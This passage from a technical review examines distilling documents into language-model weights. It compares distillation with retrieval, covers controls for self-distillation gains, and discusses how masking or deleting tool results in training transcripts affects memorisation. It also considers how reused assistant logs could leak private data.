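| Qwen2.5-3B, New York Times | 76.6 | 84.6 | 91.9 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Reddit | 59.8 | 65.6 | 75.3 | 75.6 |

Distillation beat fine-tuning in every row, by 4.7 to 10.2 points. It trailed retrieval by an average of 0.8 points with Llama-3-8B, 2.4 with Qwen2.5-14B and 7.6 with Qwen2.5-3B. The smallest model fell furthest behind, but size can't fully explain the gaps, since Llama came closer to retrieval than the larger Qwen model. Llama also trained for about ten epochs and the Qwen models for five.

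### Why distillation can match retrieval on single facts

This is partly because the search makes mistakes. When Llama-3-8B was always given the correct passage, it scored 94.7% on Amazon reviews and 84.3% on Reddit posts, compared with 86.3% and 78.6% when it relied on the search. With BM25, an older method that matches keywords, it scored 82.4% and 69.2%. On Reddit, distillation therefore beats retrieval with BM25 by about 10 points, roughly ties with the newer search, and loses by about 5 points when the passage is always correct.

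The test also suits distillation. Each question is about one fairly short passage, and the student has trained on roughly 150 questions about that passage, so it has probably already seen the fact it needs and only has to recall it.

Distillation achieves less of the gain from retrieval when documents are longer. On newspaper articles, distillation raised Llama-3-8B's score from 38.2% to 93.6%, while putting the correct article in the prompt raised it to 98.1%, so distillation achieved about 92% of the possible gain. For Cho and colleagues' best method with Llama-3.1-8B, the share was about 67% on research papers and 56% on biomedical articles, even though they trained a separate student for each document. The scoring and training differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results show that distillation doesn't always match retrieval.

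The gap between distillation and retrieval also depends on the type of question. Rakotonirina and colleagues distilled each document into its own LoRA adapter and compared the adapters with a model that had the document in its prompt. On IBM technical support questions, where the answer is a passage to extract, the adapters scored 74.3% and the model with the document scored 74.7%. On questions about company earnings, which require finding several numbers and building a formula from them, the adapters scored 49.0% and the model with the document scored 66.8%.

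### Questions that combine facts

Kujanpää and colleagues tested how well facts were combined using HotpotQA, whose questions each require information from two paragraphs. They used 1,000 questions, each with the two necessary paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. Each training question covered only one paragraph, so the students never practised combining paragraphs. The retrieval system picked ten paragraphs from the whole pool. The table shows the runs with more training data, which used 100 training questions per paragraph for Llama and 50 for Qwen.

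| Model | Untrained, closed-book | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Retrieval | Distillation and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.0 | 68.9 | 73.7 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.5 | 68.8 | 73.4 | 83.5 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.8 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 76.9 |

Distillation now trails retrieval by 6 to 14 points. Suppose someone asks, "How tight should the housing bolts be on the pump whose warranty returns go to Oslo?" A model with the Tarnfell memo and the K4 service sheet in its prompt can read that the pump is a K4 and then look up the torque. The distilled student has to recall from its weights both that the pump is a K4 and that the K4's torque is 16. If it recalls each fact correctly 90% of the time, and the two steps are independent, it answers 81% of such questions correctly.

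When a question needs two documents, retrieval can also miss either one. But once both are in the prompt, the model can combine them by reading, which it could already do. Kujanpää and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, generating training questions that draw on several documents, which would give the student practice at combining what it recalls.

Facts from different documents are even harder to combine if each document has its own adapter. Rakotonirina and colleagues retrieved several documents per question and averaged their adapters' weights. Going from one document to three reduced accuracy from 57.4% to 23.5% on technical support and from 34.5% to 4.9% on earnings reports. Accuracy held up much better with trained caches, which they joined end to end instead of averaging. On technical support, it was 70.7% with one document and 70.9% with ten.

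### Why combining them helps

Distillation can also help when retrieval misses a document, as it might with the Oslo question. The service sheet never mentions Oslo, so a search might return the memo without the sheet. An untrained model could then work out that the pump is a K4 but would have to guess the torque. A distilled student could read "K4" in the memo and recall from training that the torque is 16.

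On HotpotQA, the distilled students with retrieval scored 2.6 to 3.5 points higher than untrained models with retrieval. Extra practice at answering questions doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the fine-tuned students had the same practice. With retrieval, the fine-tuned Llama gained 0.1 points and the smaller Qwen gained 1.7. The larger Qwen lost 5.0, though its results varied a lot between runs.

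On single facts, combining distillation with retrieval adds only about 1 point on average, though in principle it could add much more. On Amazon reviews, Llama-3-8B got about 14% of questions wrong with either method alone. If those errors were independent and the model always used whichever source was right, the combination would get about 98% correct, but it got 88.5%. Some questions are probably hard for both methods, and the model doesn't always use the right source.

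The Reddit results suggest that the distilled student tends to rely on its prompt. It scored 79.5% without any passages but only 70.5% with passages from the keyword search, close to the untrained model's 69.2% with the same search. Wrong passages apparently caused it to miss questions it could have answered from memory. Training can reduce this problem. The best Reddit score with Llama and retrieval, 82.4%, came from a model trained on prompts that included irrelevant passages and, 40% of the time, lacked the correct one.

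Instructions can make a model ignore its own knowledge. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with a prompt to answer only from the retrieved passages. When the passages were true but irrelevant, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it got 83.7% of the questions right with no passages and a different instruction. The model hadn't been trained by document distillation, and the questions were about well-known people and things. But a company that distills its documents and then uses a similar prompt could lose most of the benefit of distillation.

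### Whether a gain shows that the document was learned

Distillation may raise a student's score by teaching it the document's content, but also by teaching it to answer in the expected format, commit to an answer sooner, or use knowledge it already had.

*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* tests this on competition mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers, with a teacher that normally had the correct solution in its prompt. In other runs, they instead gave the teacher incorrect solutions, solutions to different problems, or general examples of good reasoning. The students still improved substantially, and in some settings the irrelevant material worked better than the correct solutions.

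Giving the teacher a one-line instruction could help the student more than giving it the correct solutions. Students gained an average of 10.6 points when the teacher had the solutions, 17.5 when it had an instruction to be brief, and 16.9 when it had an instruction to pick an approach and stick to it. An instruction to question every step added only 1.7 points. The helpful instructions concentrated the teacher's predictions on a few tokens, which the researchers suggest caused part of the gain.

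For example, suppose a student has to make five choices to solve a problem, each between one right option and one wrong one, and gives the right option a probability of 0.6 each time. It solves the problem 8% of the time. If training squares the two probabilities and rescales them, the right option rises to 0.69 and the success rate to 16%. The student does better because it picks the option it already favored more often, without having learned any mathematics.

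*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* includes a control in which the teacher has no solution. The student could still learn from this teacher, because the teacher could think step by step before answering while the student had to answer directly during training. The table shows how much Qwen3-1.7B improved on held-out problems after 100 training steps.

| What the teacher had | Gain in points |
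|---|---|
| No reference | 1.80 |
| The answer to another problem | 1.67 |
| The correct answer | 2.41 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 |
| A complete record of the reasoning | 2.38 |

More than half of the largest gain occurred without any reference. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing six kinds of reference. But in a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete reasoning added 2.0 points after 50 steps, so the content of the reference can matter.

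*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the solution the teacher received. With an 8-billion-parameter model, average scores rose from 62.1% to 66.7% when the teacher had full solutions, 66.8% when it had only the final answers, and 67.2% when it had only a description of the type of problem. The descriptions averaged 18 tokens and the solutions 657. The full solutions produced the largest initial KL divergence between teacher and student, so here too a larger divergence didn't mean the student learned more.

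### What carries over to factual documents

These studies all concern reasoning, where a student often has the necessary knowledge but uses it unreliably. With a new document, the student doesn't yet have the facts. If it gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 at the start of the return code, squaring and rescaling those probabilities leaves them all at 0.1, so making its predictions more decisive doesn't help.

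*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* has a similar test, with invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour". The teacher's prompt included the fact, while the student's had only the question. When the teacher wrote the training answers, the student quickly learned answers of every length tested, from 4 to 32 tokens. There were only eight facts of each length, but a better format or more confident style could not have produced the made-up words. Together with Cho and colleagues' random codes, this is good evidence that distillation can move facts into the weights.

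The results on real documents are less clear. The untrained Llama-3-8B already answered 38.2% of the newspaper questions, so it evidently knew or could guess some of the answers. Practice can also raise scores, since Caccia and colleagues' extractor raised them without any information from the test documents. A student can also improve its word-overlap scores by writing shorter answers that resemble the references.

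So the reasoning studies justify doubting a raw gain, but they don't show how much of a gain on documents comes from practice. A comparison with the untrained model doesn't show this either.

### A control with the wrong documents

A better comparison would train matched students on different documents:

1. Split a collection of similar documents into halves A and B, and add a different random code to each document.
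2. Train one student on questions about A and another on questions about B. Use the same starting model, number of questions and training steps for both.
3. Test both students and the untrained model on facts that appear only in A, including the codes.
4. Repeat the test with facts that appear only in B, in case one half is easier.

Suppose the untrained model correctly answers 20% of the questions about A, the student trained on B 30%, and the student trained on A 85%. Of the 65-point gain, 10 points then come from practice and 55 from the content of the documents. If both students scored 85%, the documents in A would have contributed nothing. The codes provide a check, since the student trained on B should do no better than chance on A's codes.

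Each student needs questions about its own documents. If the developer kept the questions about A but gave the teacher documents from B, the teacher would often answer that the documents don't contain the answer. The student would learn to decline and score lower, which would make learning the right documents look more valuable than it is. The questions can also reveal facts, as in "Why do failed K4 pumps go to Oslo?"

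Kujanpää and colleagues trained a separate student for each of their four collections, so they could run a rough version of this test without more training by giving the Wikipedia questions to the student trained on newspaper articles. Any improvement over the untrained model would have to come from something other than the Wikipedia passages.

### When the document returns

*When Context Returns* found that giving a distilled student its context back can lower its accuracy, in tests with system prompts, games and maths. The effect was clearest in 8 of the 14 combinations of model and task, where a substantial share of correct answers became wrong.

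Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, learned to answer medical questions without a system prompt and scored 74.8% that way. With the prompt restored, it scored 65.3%, below the original model's 73.2% with the same prompt. Of the questions it answered correctly without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong with it, a share called the harm rate.

The cause they propose is that the loss says nothing about this situation. It trains the student to match the teacher when the context is absent, while its predictions with the context can drift as the shared weights change. Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

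$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{distill} + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(P_S(\cdot \mid q) \parallel P_S(\cdot \mid c, q)\big)$$

The added term pulls the student's predictions with the context c towards its predictions without c. When computing this term, the developer treats the predictions without c as fixed, so only the predictions with c are pulled. The weight β was usually 0.5, and the method needs one more pass through the student per training step. In the medical example, the method raised accuracy with the prompt to 75.3%, left accuracy without the prompt almost unchanged at 74.7%, and cut the harm rate to 1.6%.

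Anchoring lowered the harm rate in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average drop across all 14 was 7.2 points. The exact rates for the two games call for some caution because the student played each game once with randomly sampled moves, so it could win without the context and lose with it by luck. In one version of Frozen Lake, the harm rate was 41.2%, but two independent attempts with the same win rates would have given 47.4%. The fall in the win rate from 63.8% without the context to 52.6% with it is better evidence that the context did damage.

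Anchoring can also do harm if the student still needs the context. In another version of Frozen Lake, the ordinary distilled student won 73.4% of games without the context and 86.5% with it. After anchoring, the student won 74.5% without it and only 70.1% with it. The same could happen with documents. If a student gives "16" a probability of 0.2 without the K4 sheet and 0.9 with it, anchoring pulls the 0.9 down towards 0.2.

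None of the 14 combinations used documents. The closest was a separate test on predicting types of chemical reaction, where the context included retrieved examples. With that context, the distilled student scored 83.0% and the anchored student 83.8%. The untrained model already did worse with the context than without it (74.0% against 86.7%), so distillation didn't create the problem.

Kujanpää and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Adding retrieval to their distilled students raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 rows of the Squadshifts table, all except Llama on Reddit posts. But average scores can hide answers that changed from right to wrong, and the researchers didn't report a harm rate.

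### Reworded and reversed questions

People won't ask about a document in the words of the training questions. The Squadshifts scores give some assurance that the student can handle new wording, because different models wrote the training and test questions. With about 150 training questions per passage, though, some must have come close to a test question by chance. Grouping the test questions by their similarity to the nearest training question, and scoring each group separately, would show how much this raised the scores. Cho and colleagues' code test can't show whether the student handles new wording, because it uses the same sentence to request every code.

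Reversing a fact is a harder test. A student that has learned to answer "Oslo" when asked where failed K4 pumps go may not be able to say which pumps go to Oslo. Training raises the probability of "Oslo" after a question about the K4, but it doesn't directly raise the probability of "K4" after a question about Oslo. A model with the memo in its prompt can use the fact in either direction.

Cho and colleagues asked only for the code that belongs to a key, never the reverse. Kujanpää and colleagues' test sets may contain reversed questions, but their scores don't separate them. The obvious precaution is to generate training questions in both directions. To find out whether a student can reverse facts by itself, a developer would have to train it on only one direction of some facts and test it on the other.

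### When the document changes

If Tarnfell moves its workshop from Oslo to Trondheim, a search system with the new memo can correct the distilled student only when the search finds the memo. Otherwise, the student may confidently answer that the pump should go to the old address, whereas an untrained model would have no learned bias toward Oslo.

If the search does find the new memo, the prompt contradicts the weights. The Reddit results suggest that the student would often follow the prompt, since it seemed to follow wrong passages over what it had learned. However, those passages were about other posts, and a new version of the same memo might have a different effect. Anchoring could make the student less likely to use the new memo, because it trains the student to give the same answer with the memo as without it. That might teach it to ignore the memo, including any later version.

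If the developer retrains the student with questions about the new memo but leaves the old ones in the training set, the student splits its answers between Oslo and Trondheim, as with the K4 and K6 torques. The developer has to remove the old questions and answers, or put a date in each question. Even training without conflicting answers may not be enough, since Padmanabhan and colleagues' best students still got more than half of the questions about changed facts wrong.

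A direct test would distill the Oslo memo into the model, then ask about warranty returns with the Trondheim memo in the prompt, with an unrelated document, and with no document. Answers that name Oslo should be counted separately from other errors, because an employee would find the outdated address as plausible as the current one. Repeating the test after retraining on the new memo would show whether the model still gives the old answer when someone rewords the question.

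## What happens when tool results are removed from a transcript, and when they are only masked

Developers often train assistants on transcripts of earlier work, which can include documents the assistant looked up. Suppose a Tarnfell employee asks where to send a K4 that has failed under warranty. The assistant searches the company's files for "K4 warranty return", and the search tool returns the memo. The assistant answers, "Send it to the Oslo workshop and write return code 7318 on the label." Researchers call the full record of question, search, memo and answer a trajectory.

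A developer can train a student on this trajectory in three ways:

- Keep the memo in the text and train the student to predict it, along with everything the assistant wrote.
- Keep the memo in the text but exclude its tokens from the loss. The rule that excludes them is a loss mask.
- Delete the search and the memo, and train on only the question and the answer.

For a trajectory with tokens x_1 to x_n, the ordinary next-token loss with a mask is

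$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_j m_j} \sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j \log P_S(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

Here m_j is 1 if token j counts towards the loss and 0 if it is masked. The student predicts token j from x_{<j}, the text before it. A masked token stays in that text, so the student can still use it to predict later tokens. Deleting a token removes it from both the text and the loss.

Suppose the return code has four digits, each a single token, and the student gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99 if the code appears earlier in its input and 0.1 if it doesn't. The total loss on the four digits is about 0.04 nats when the student can copy them and 9.2 nats when it can't.

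| Treatment of the memo | Loss on the code in the memo | Loss on the code in the answer | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and a target | 9.2 | 0.04 | Reproducing the memo, then copying from it |
| Visible but masked | None | 0.04 | Copying from the memo |
| Deleted | None | 9.2 | Recalling the code |

If the memo is a target, the student has to predict "7318" after reading only the question, the search and the start of the memo. None of that text contains the code, so training pushes the student to memorize it. If the memo is masked, the code first contributes to the loss in the answer, where the student can copy it from the memo. Most models can already do that, so the student has little to learn from it.

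Deleting the tool result turns the example into context distillation with hard targets, where the assistant is the teacher and the memo is the privileged context. A logging system that doesn't save tool results could produce the same training data by accident.

Deleting the memo has a similar effect if the assistant took notes. Suppose it wrote "The memo gives Oslo and code 7318" before answering, and the developer deletes the memo but keeps the notes. The student has to recall the code when writing the notes, but can copy it from there into the answer. The developer can therefore find the first training target that contains the fact and check whether anything before it supplies the fact.

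This reasoning predicts, but doesn't prove, that the student retains little of a masked document's content. The document still affects the student's predictions, and therefore the weight updates, so the weights could still encode some of that content.

### Codes the model can copy and codes it has to recall

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested this at OpenAI with canaries, which are synthetic secrets planted in training data to measure how well a model remembers them. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a model with public weights, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They added an invented customer name and a random four-digit reference code to 64 of the training examples. In these examples, the target response always contained the topic, the name and the code, while the input either showed the code or had the word "redacted"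 in its place.

The loss covered only the response in both conditions, so the visible code corresponds to a masked tool result and the redacted code to a deleted one. The study has no condition in which the model is trained to predict the input.

After training, the researchers hid the code in the input and ranked all 10,000 four-digit codes by the probability that the model gave them. If the correct code has rank r among the candidates in a set Y, its exposure is

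$$\text{exposure}(r) = \log_2 |Y| - \log_2 r$$

The maximum exposure is log₂ 10,000, or 13.29 bits, for a code ranked first. A code ranked 100th has an exposure of 6.64 bits, and one ranked 5,000th has 1 bit. A model that has learned nothing about the codes should rank half of them in the top 5,000, so its median exposure should be about 1 bit. Models trained without canaries had a measured median of 0.98 bits.

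The researchers ran similar tests with two other models. Qwen3-14B learned to answer questions about financial tables, and the target answers for its 32 canaries also included a four-digit code. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can process images, learned to locate buttons and fields in screenshots. Its canaries were screenshots containing a code such as "PRJ-TQW7-2KMP", which the model had to type into a search field. The researchers compared each of these longer codes with 19,999 random alternatives, so the maximum exposure was 14.29.

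| Model | Code in the training input | Appearances of each canary | Median exposure with the code hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Visible | 4 | 0.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Visible | 64 | 1.18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Redacted | 4 | 3.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Redacted | 8 | 8.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Redacted | 16 | 13.29 (maximum) |
| Qwen3-14B | Visible | 512 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | Redacted | 16 | 2.46 |
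| Qwen3-14B | Redacted | 32 | 13.29 (maximum) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Visible | 128 | 1.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Redacted | 4 | 14.29 (maximum) |

With visible codes, exposure stayed near 1 even after heavy repetition. In the Qwen3-14B runs with 512 appearances, canaries made up 62% of the training examples. The visible-code figures for GPT-OSS-20B come from only one run at each number of appearances, while the Qwen3-14B figure combines three runs and the Qwen2.5-VL-7B figure combines six.

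The researchers then replaced the visible code with a different one at test time, because a model that had memorized the original might still write it. GPT-OSS-20B wrote the replacement for all 64 canaries. After 128 appearances, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the replacement in 91.2% of cases and never wrote the original. The models had learned to copy whatever code they were shown, without linking particular codes to particular customers or screenshots.

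A model that reaches maximum exposure may still not write the code when asked. After 16 appearances with redacted codes, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the correct code first in 199 of 216 tests but wrote it in only 73. After 32 appearances, all four image models tested ranked every correct code first and wrote 96% to 100% of them correctly.

### How many appearances are enough

The 16 appearances that GPT-OSS-20B needed aren't a general threshold. When it was trained on canaries that appeared 4, 16, 32 and 64 times in the same run, those that appeared only four times also reached the maximum. In runs where every canary appeared four times, the median was 3.95. The mixed runs contained about seven times as many canary examples, so it isn't clear whether the frequent canaries helped the rare ones or the model just had more practice at recalling codes.

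Exposure also depends on when the canaries appear in training. For canaries that appeared eight times under a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.68 for those in the first fifth of training, 8.74 for the middle fifth and 13.29 for the last. When the learning rate fell towards zero during training, the order reversed, with medians of 8.76, 8.16 and 1.32. The model has seen late examples more recently, but it learns little from them if the updates have become tiny by then.

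If these results carry over to transcripts, a developer can't assume that a deleted memo is safe just because only four employees asked about it. Other deleted memos in the same training set might make the student better at recalling it. This is an inference from experiments that used four-digit codes, not real search results.

### When the answer changes the form of the source

An assistant often transforms what it reads in a document, for example by converting a unit, adding up a column or translating a sentence. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a simple version of this by showing the code in encoded form in the input and requiring the original code in the response.

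One encoding wrote the four-digit code as a binary number, so 2893 became 00101101001101. Another added each digit to the one before it, kept only the last digit of the sum, and replaced that with a fruit. With apple as 0, cherry as 2 and kiwi as 7, 2893 became "cherry apple kiwi cherry". Both inputs fully determined the code, but a model had to work it out.

Exposure with these encodings was generally between that of the visible and redacted conditions. For the screenshots, the researchers encoded each of the eight characters after the prefix in binary. After four appearances, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's median exposure was 6.58 for binary codes and 14.29, the maximum, for redacted codes. By 32 appearances, it had reached the maximum for binary codes too.

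They also combined two simpler changes, reversing blocks of characters and shifting each letter or digit along its sequence. The instruction told the model how to undo each change. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after four appearances.

| Change to the displayed code | Median exposure with the code hidden |
|---|---|
| Each character shifted by 1 | 1.62 |
| Each character shifted by 4 | 3.05 |
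| All eight characters reversed and shifted by 4 | 8.76 |
| Code redacted | 14.29 |

With reversal alone, exposure was between 1.2 and 1.9, close to the result for plain copying.

A likely explanation is that models memorize the code when they can't work it out from the input. Before fine-tuning, two smaller Qwen models copied all 256 new codes given as plain digits, but none given in binary or as fruit. After training in which each canary appeared 64 times, they answered all 64 encoded training codes correctly, but still decoded none of the 256 new binary codes and only four or five of the new fruit codes. They had mostly memorized which answer went with each encoded string and learned very little about decoding.

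More capable models may memorize less from the same encoded examples. After 128 appearances in binary, median exposure was 2.71 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 13.79 for the 7-billion-parameter version, though the two models also had different training settings. The researchers conjecture that more capable models rely more on the encoded code and less on the rest of the input.

High exposure after training on encoded codes rarely led to exact recall. With the source area of the screenshot removed, none of the four image models wrote a single code correctly after binary training, no matter how often the code had appeared, although they could rank the right code above thousands of others. The researchers warn that other prompts or sampling methods might still recover the codes.

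The results suggest that masking a document protects best when the answer copies from it. Suppose the K4 service sheet gives the torque as 16 newton metres, and the assistant answers "11.8 foot-pounds" for an American customer. A student that can convert the units can get "11.8" from the visible sheet, but one that can't might learn to associate "11.8" with the K4, even though the sheet was in its prompt. This is also an inference, and the researchers caution that unstructured data may behave differently from codes and that low exposure with visible codes isn't a general guarantee of privacy.

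A direct test would put a random code in a search result, have the assistant use it in an answer, and train one student to predict the result, another with the result masked, and a third with it deleted. Some answers should copy the code and others should transform it. The student trained to predict the result would probably memorize the code, as the models with redacted codes did, because it too has to predict the code before seeing it.

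### Why developers mask tool results

Developers who train agents with reinforcement learning have another reason to use masks. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a 31-billion-parameter model at JPMorganChase to turn questions into database queries. The model can run a draft query, inspect a column or search the stored values, and it has up to eight turns to reach a final query. Its trajectories therefore contain many rows of raw data from the database.

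For each question, training samples 16 trajectories and scores them, mainly on whether the final query returns the right result. It then makes the tokens in above-average trajectories more probable and those in below-average ones less probable. Without a mask, this would also apply to the returned rows, which the model didn't write. If an above-average trajectory included a list of customers, the model would be rewarded for predicting that list.

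Kakkar and colleagues mask these rows because training on them would encourage the model to memorize the contents of particular databases and would distort the updates with tokens the model never chose. The rows stay visible, so the model can still use them to repair its query. The researchers want the model to learn when and how to inspect a database.

The canary results somewhat support the first reason, since models retained almost nothing of codes that were visible but masked. But those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may behave differently. The model's 74.3% accuracy on the benchmark's development questions reflects the whole training process, so we can infer little from it about the mask.

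A mask also has to cover the right tokens. In *Tool-Star* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a search request or a piece of code in the middle of its reasoning. The system runs it and inserts the result into the same text between two markers, and the model continues from there. A developer who trains on everything after the question would also train on these results, unless the mask excludes the text between the markers.

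### Removing hints on purpose

Some developers delete retrieved text because they want the student to learn from it. In *Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills*, Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei (2025) deleted retrieved advice for agents in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, an agent uses text commands to carry out household tasks, such as cooling a pan and putting it on the stove. In WebShop, an agent looks for a product that matches a description.

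The method has four stages:

1. Run the agent on 1,200 training tasks in each environment and collect its successes and failures.
2. Have GPT-4o turn each failure into one to four short hints, such as a reminder to open a container before putting something in it.
3. Run the agent again with three relevant hints in its prompt, and keep the successful trajectories.
4. Delete the hints, along with the worked examples that were in every prompt, and train a LoRA adapter on what remains.

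For comparison, the researchers trained another adapter on the successes from the first stage, when the agent had no hints. The table shows averages over two agent prompt styles. The WebShop score includes partial credit for products that match some of the description.

| Model | Method | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Untrained | 79.9 | 38.5 | 60.9 |
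| Qwen2.5-14B | Untrained, with hints | 82.1 | 43.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Trained on successes without hints | 85.5 | 43.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Trained with hints deleted | 91.0 | 43.5 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 26.5 | 13.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained, with hints | 71.3 | 8.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on successes without hints | 62.7 | 22.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained with hints deleted | 73.9 | 22.5 | 61.0 |

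The students with deleted hints did at least as well as the untrained models that still had them. They also used fewer tokens than the models with hints. With the larger model, the saving was 17% in ALFWorld and 61% in WebShop.

Training on successes without hints is the fairer baseline. Over that baseline, the larger model gained 5.6 points in ALFWorld, or seven or eight of the 134 test tasks, and almost nothing in WebShop. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be chance.

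The smaller model gained 11.2 points in ALFWorld, but it probably also had more training data. If its success rates on the training tasks were similar to those on the test tasks, it would have had about 320 successful trajectories without hints and 855 with them. The larger model would have had about 960 and 985, so the amount of data is less likely to explain its gain.

Keeping only good trajectories also accounts for part of the improvement. In WebShop, hints lowered the smaller model's score from 28.1 to 18.5, but the student trained on the better attempts that model made with those hints scored 61.0.

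Ibrahim and colleagues deleted the hints but didn't mask the environment's output. Their loss covers the whole remaining trajectory, including descriptions of what the agent found in each cupboard, so the student was trained to reproduce the contents of the rooms as well as to recall the effect of the hints. Because the test rooms had new layouts, we can't tell from the scores whether the student memorized the old ones. The hints were general advice with placeholders instead of names, so the results are evidence that deletion can teach habits, but not that it can teach facts like the return code.

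Kakkar and colleagues use deletion and masking in the same project. Before reinforcement learning, they gave their model the correct query as guidance while it wrote out its reasoning for questions it had failed in all 16 attempts. They kept the reasoning that led to a working query and didn't reveal the guidance, then trained the model on it together with the model's own correct solutions to easier questions. The model then solved 81.3% of development questions at least once in 16 attempts, up from 76.9%. Those questions concerned databases that weren't in the training set, so the model can't have solved them by remembering the queries it had been shown.

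## How reused assistant logs can teach a model private documents

A company that trains a model on its assistant's old conversations can distill a document into the model without meaning to. Suppose Tarnfell keeps its pay table in an HR folder that only HR staff and managers can open. A manager asks the company's assistant what a grade 6 service technician earns. The assistant finds the table and answers, "Grade 6 runs from 612,000 to 694,000 kroner a year." The manager gives the answer a thumbs up, and Tarnfell later fine-tunes a new model on the assistant's best-rated answers. The export script saves only each question and its answer, so the training file contains the pay band but not the pay table.

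An apprentice who can't open the HR folder then asks the new model the same question. The folder's access rules still work, so Tarnfell's search finds nothing for the apprentice, just as Microsoft's workplace assistant can't use a SharePoint folder to answer someone who has no access to it. But training has raised the probability of "612,000" after this question, so the new model may give the band from its weights.

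One logged answer might not be enough to teach the model a private detail. In the canary experiments with redacted codes, median exposure reached its maximum after 4 to 32 appearances, depending on the model. A pay band could easily come up that often during one round of salary reviews.

### Where the source drops out

Tarnfell's script drops the tool messages because it only needs questions and answers. A privacy rule could also lead a developer to remove them. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, as of 28 August 2026, restrictions on some connected apps can exclude "particular tool responses" from training. OpenAI doesn't specify there whether it deletes those responses, masks them or leaves out the whole conversation. If a developer deletes the tool responses but trains on the answers, the model could memorize the document the rule was meant to protect.

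A script that shortens long conversations to fit a training limit can remove the source of an answer. Suppose the pay table is near the start of a 10,000-token HR handbook, the question and answer add 200 tokens, and the limit is 8,192. A script that keeps the question and answer and cuts the start of the handbook removes 2,008 tokens, including the table. Masking the rest of the handbook doesn't help, because the passage copied into the answer is gone. Cutting the end of the conversation instead would remove the answer, so the model would have no pay band to learn.

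When a conversation gets long, some assistants replace earlier turns with a summary, such as "The user is budgeting for two grade 6 hires at 612,000 to 694,000 each." If the developer trains the model to write this summary without showing it the earlier turns, the model has to recall the pay band, as with the assistant's notes about the return code. If the summary is only an input, the model can copy the pay band from it in later answers.

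Preference training takes a question with a better and a worse answer and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. For Tarnfell, the better answer might be the pay band and the worse one "I can't find that information." If the pay table is missing from the input, this pair teaches the model the band, and also teaches it to prefer giving a figure over admitting it doesn't have one. The apprentice should have received the answer marked worse. After this training, even a model that hasn't memorized the band might invent one.

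A complete log can have a similar effect if the training method hides part of it from the student. In *Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on their own trajectories this way. After each round of tasks, the same model acted as teacher and rescored the agent's actions with extra material in its prompt, including the rest of the trajectory and useful trajectories from earlier tasks. The researchers picked these earlier trajectories by word overlap with the current task. The student had only the information available to the agent when it acted. Scores rose by up to 59.7% relative to the untrained model across household tasks, science experiments and search-based questions, although results on the search questions changed little from round to round.

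Those experiments used standard research benchmarks. In Tarnfell's logs, the apprentice's question would closely match the manager's earlier one, so the method could put the manager's conversation in the teacher's prompt when the teacher scores the reply to the apprentice. The loss would then push the student towards giving the pay band, even though the apprentice's own conversation contains nothing restricted. This is an inference from how the method works, and the researchers didn't test it.

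### Deleted files and highly rated answers

The logged answer is a separate copy of the pay band, so the log still contains "612,000 to 694,000" even if Tarnfell deletes the pay table or runs a script that removes attachments. Google warns people who connect Gmail to its Search services that deleting data in Gmail doesn't delete their Search history, which Google can still use for training. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

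Deleting a log doesn't change the weights of a model that has already trained on the answer in it. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* says that people's rights over its training dataset are limited and that the process for acting on their requests is complex.

Choosing the best-rated answers may increase the share that came from private documents. This is an inference from how people probably rate answers. A manager who asks about pay will find a figure more useful than advice to contact HR. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 logged answers quote a document, and users give a thumbs up to 40% of those and 20% of the others. Of the 260 answers with a thumbs up, 120 quote a document, so their share rises from 30% to 46%. The share rises whenever people rate document-based answers more highly than others.

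A rating can also bring in a conversation that would otherwise stay out of training. According to OpenAI's *Data controls FAQ*, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates one of the responses, even if the user has opted out of training. Similarly, if a Gemini app user has turned off activity saving and then submits feedback, Google may use the last 24 hours of their chats, including data from connected apps.

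### What providers promise about derived answers

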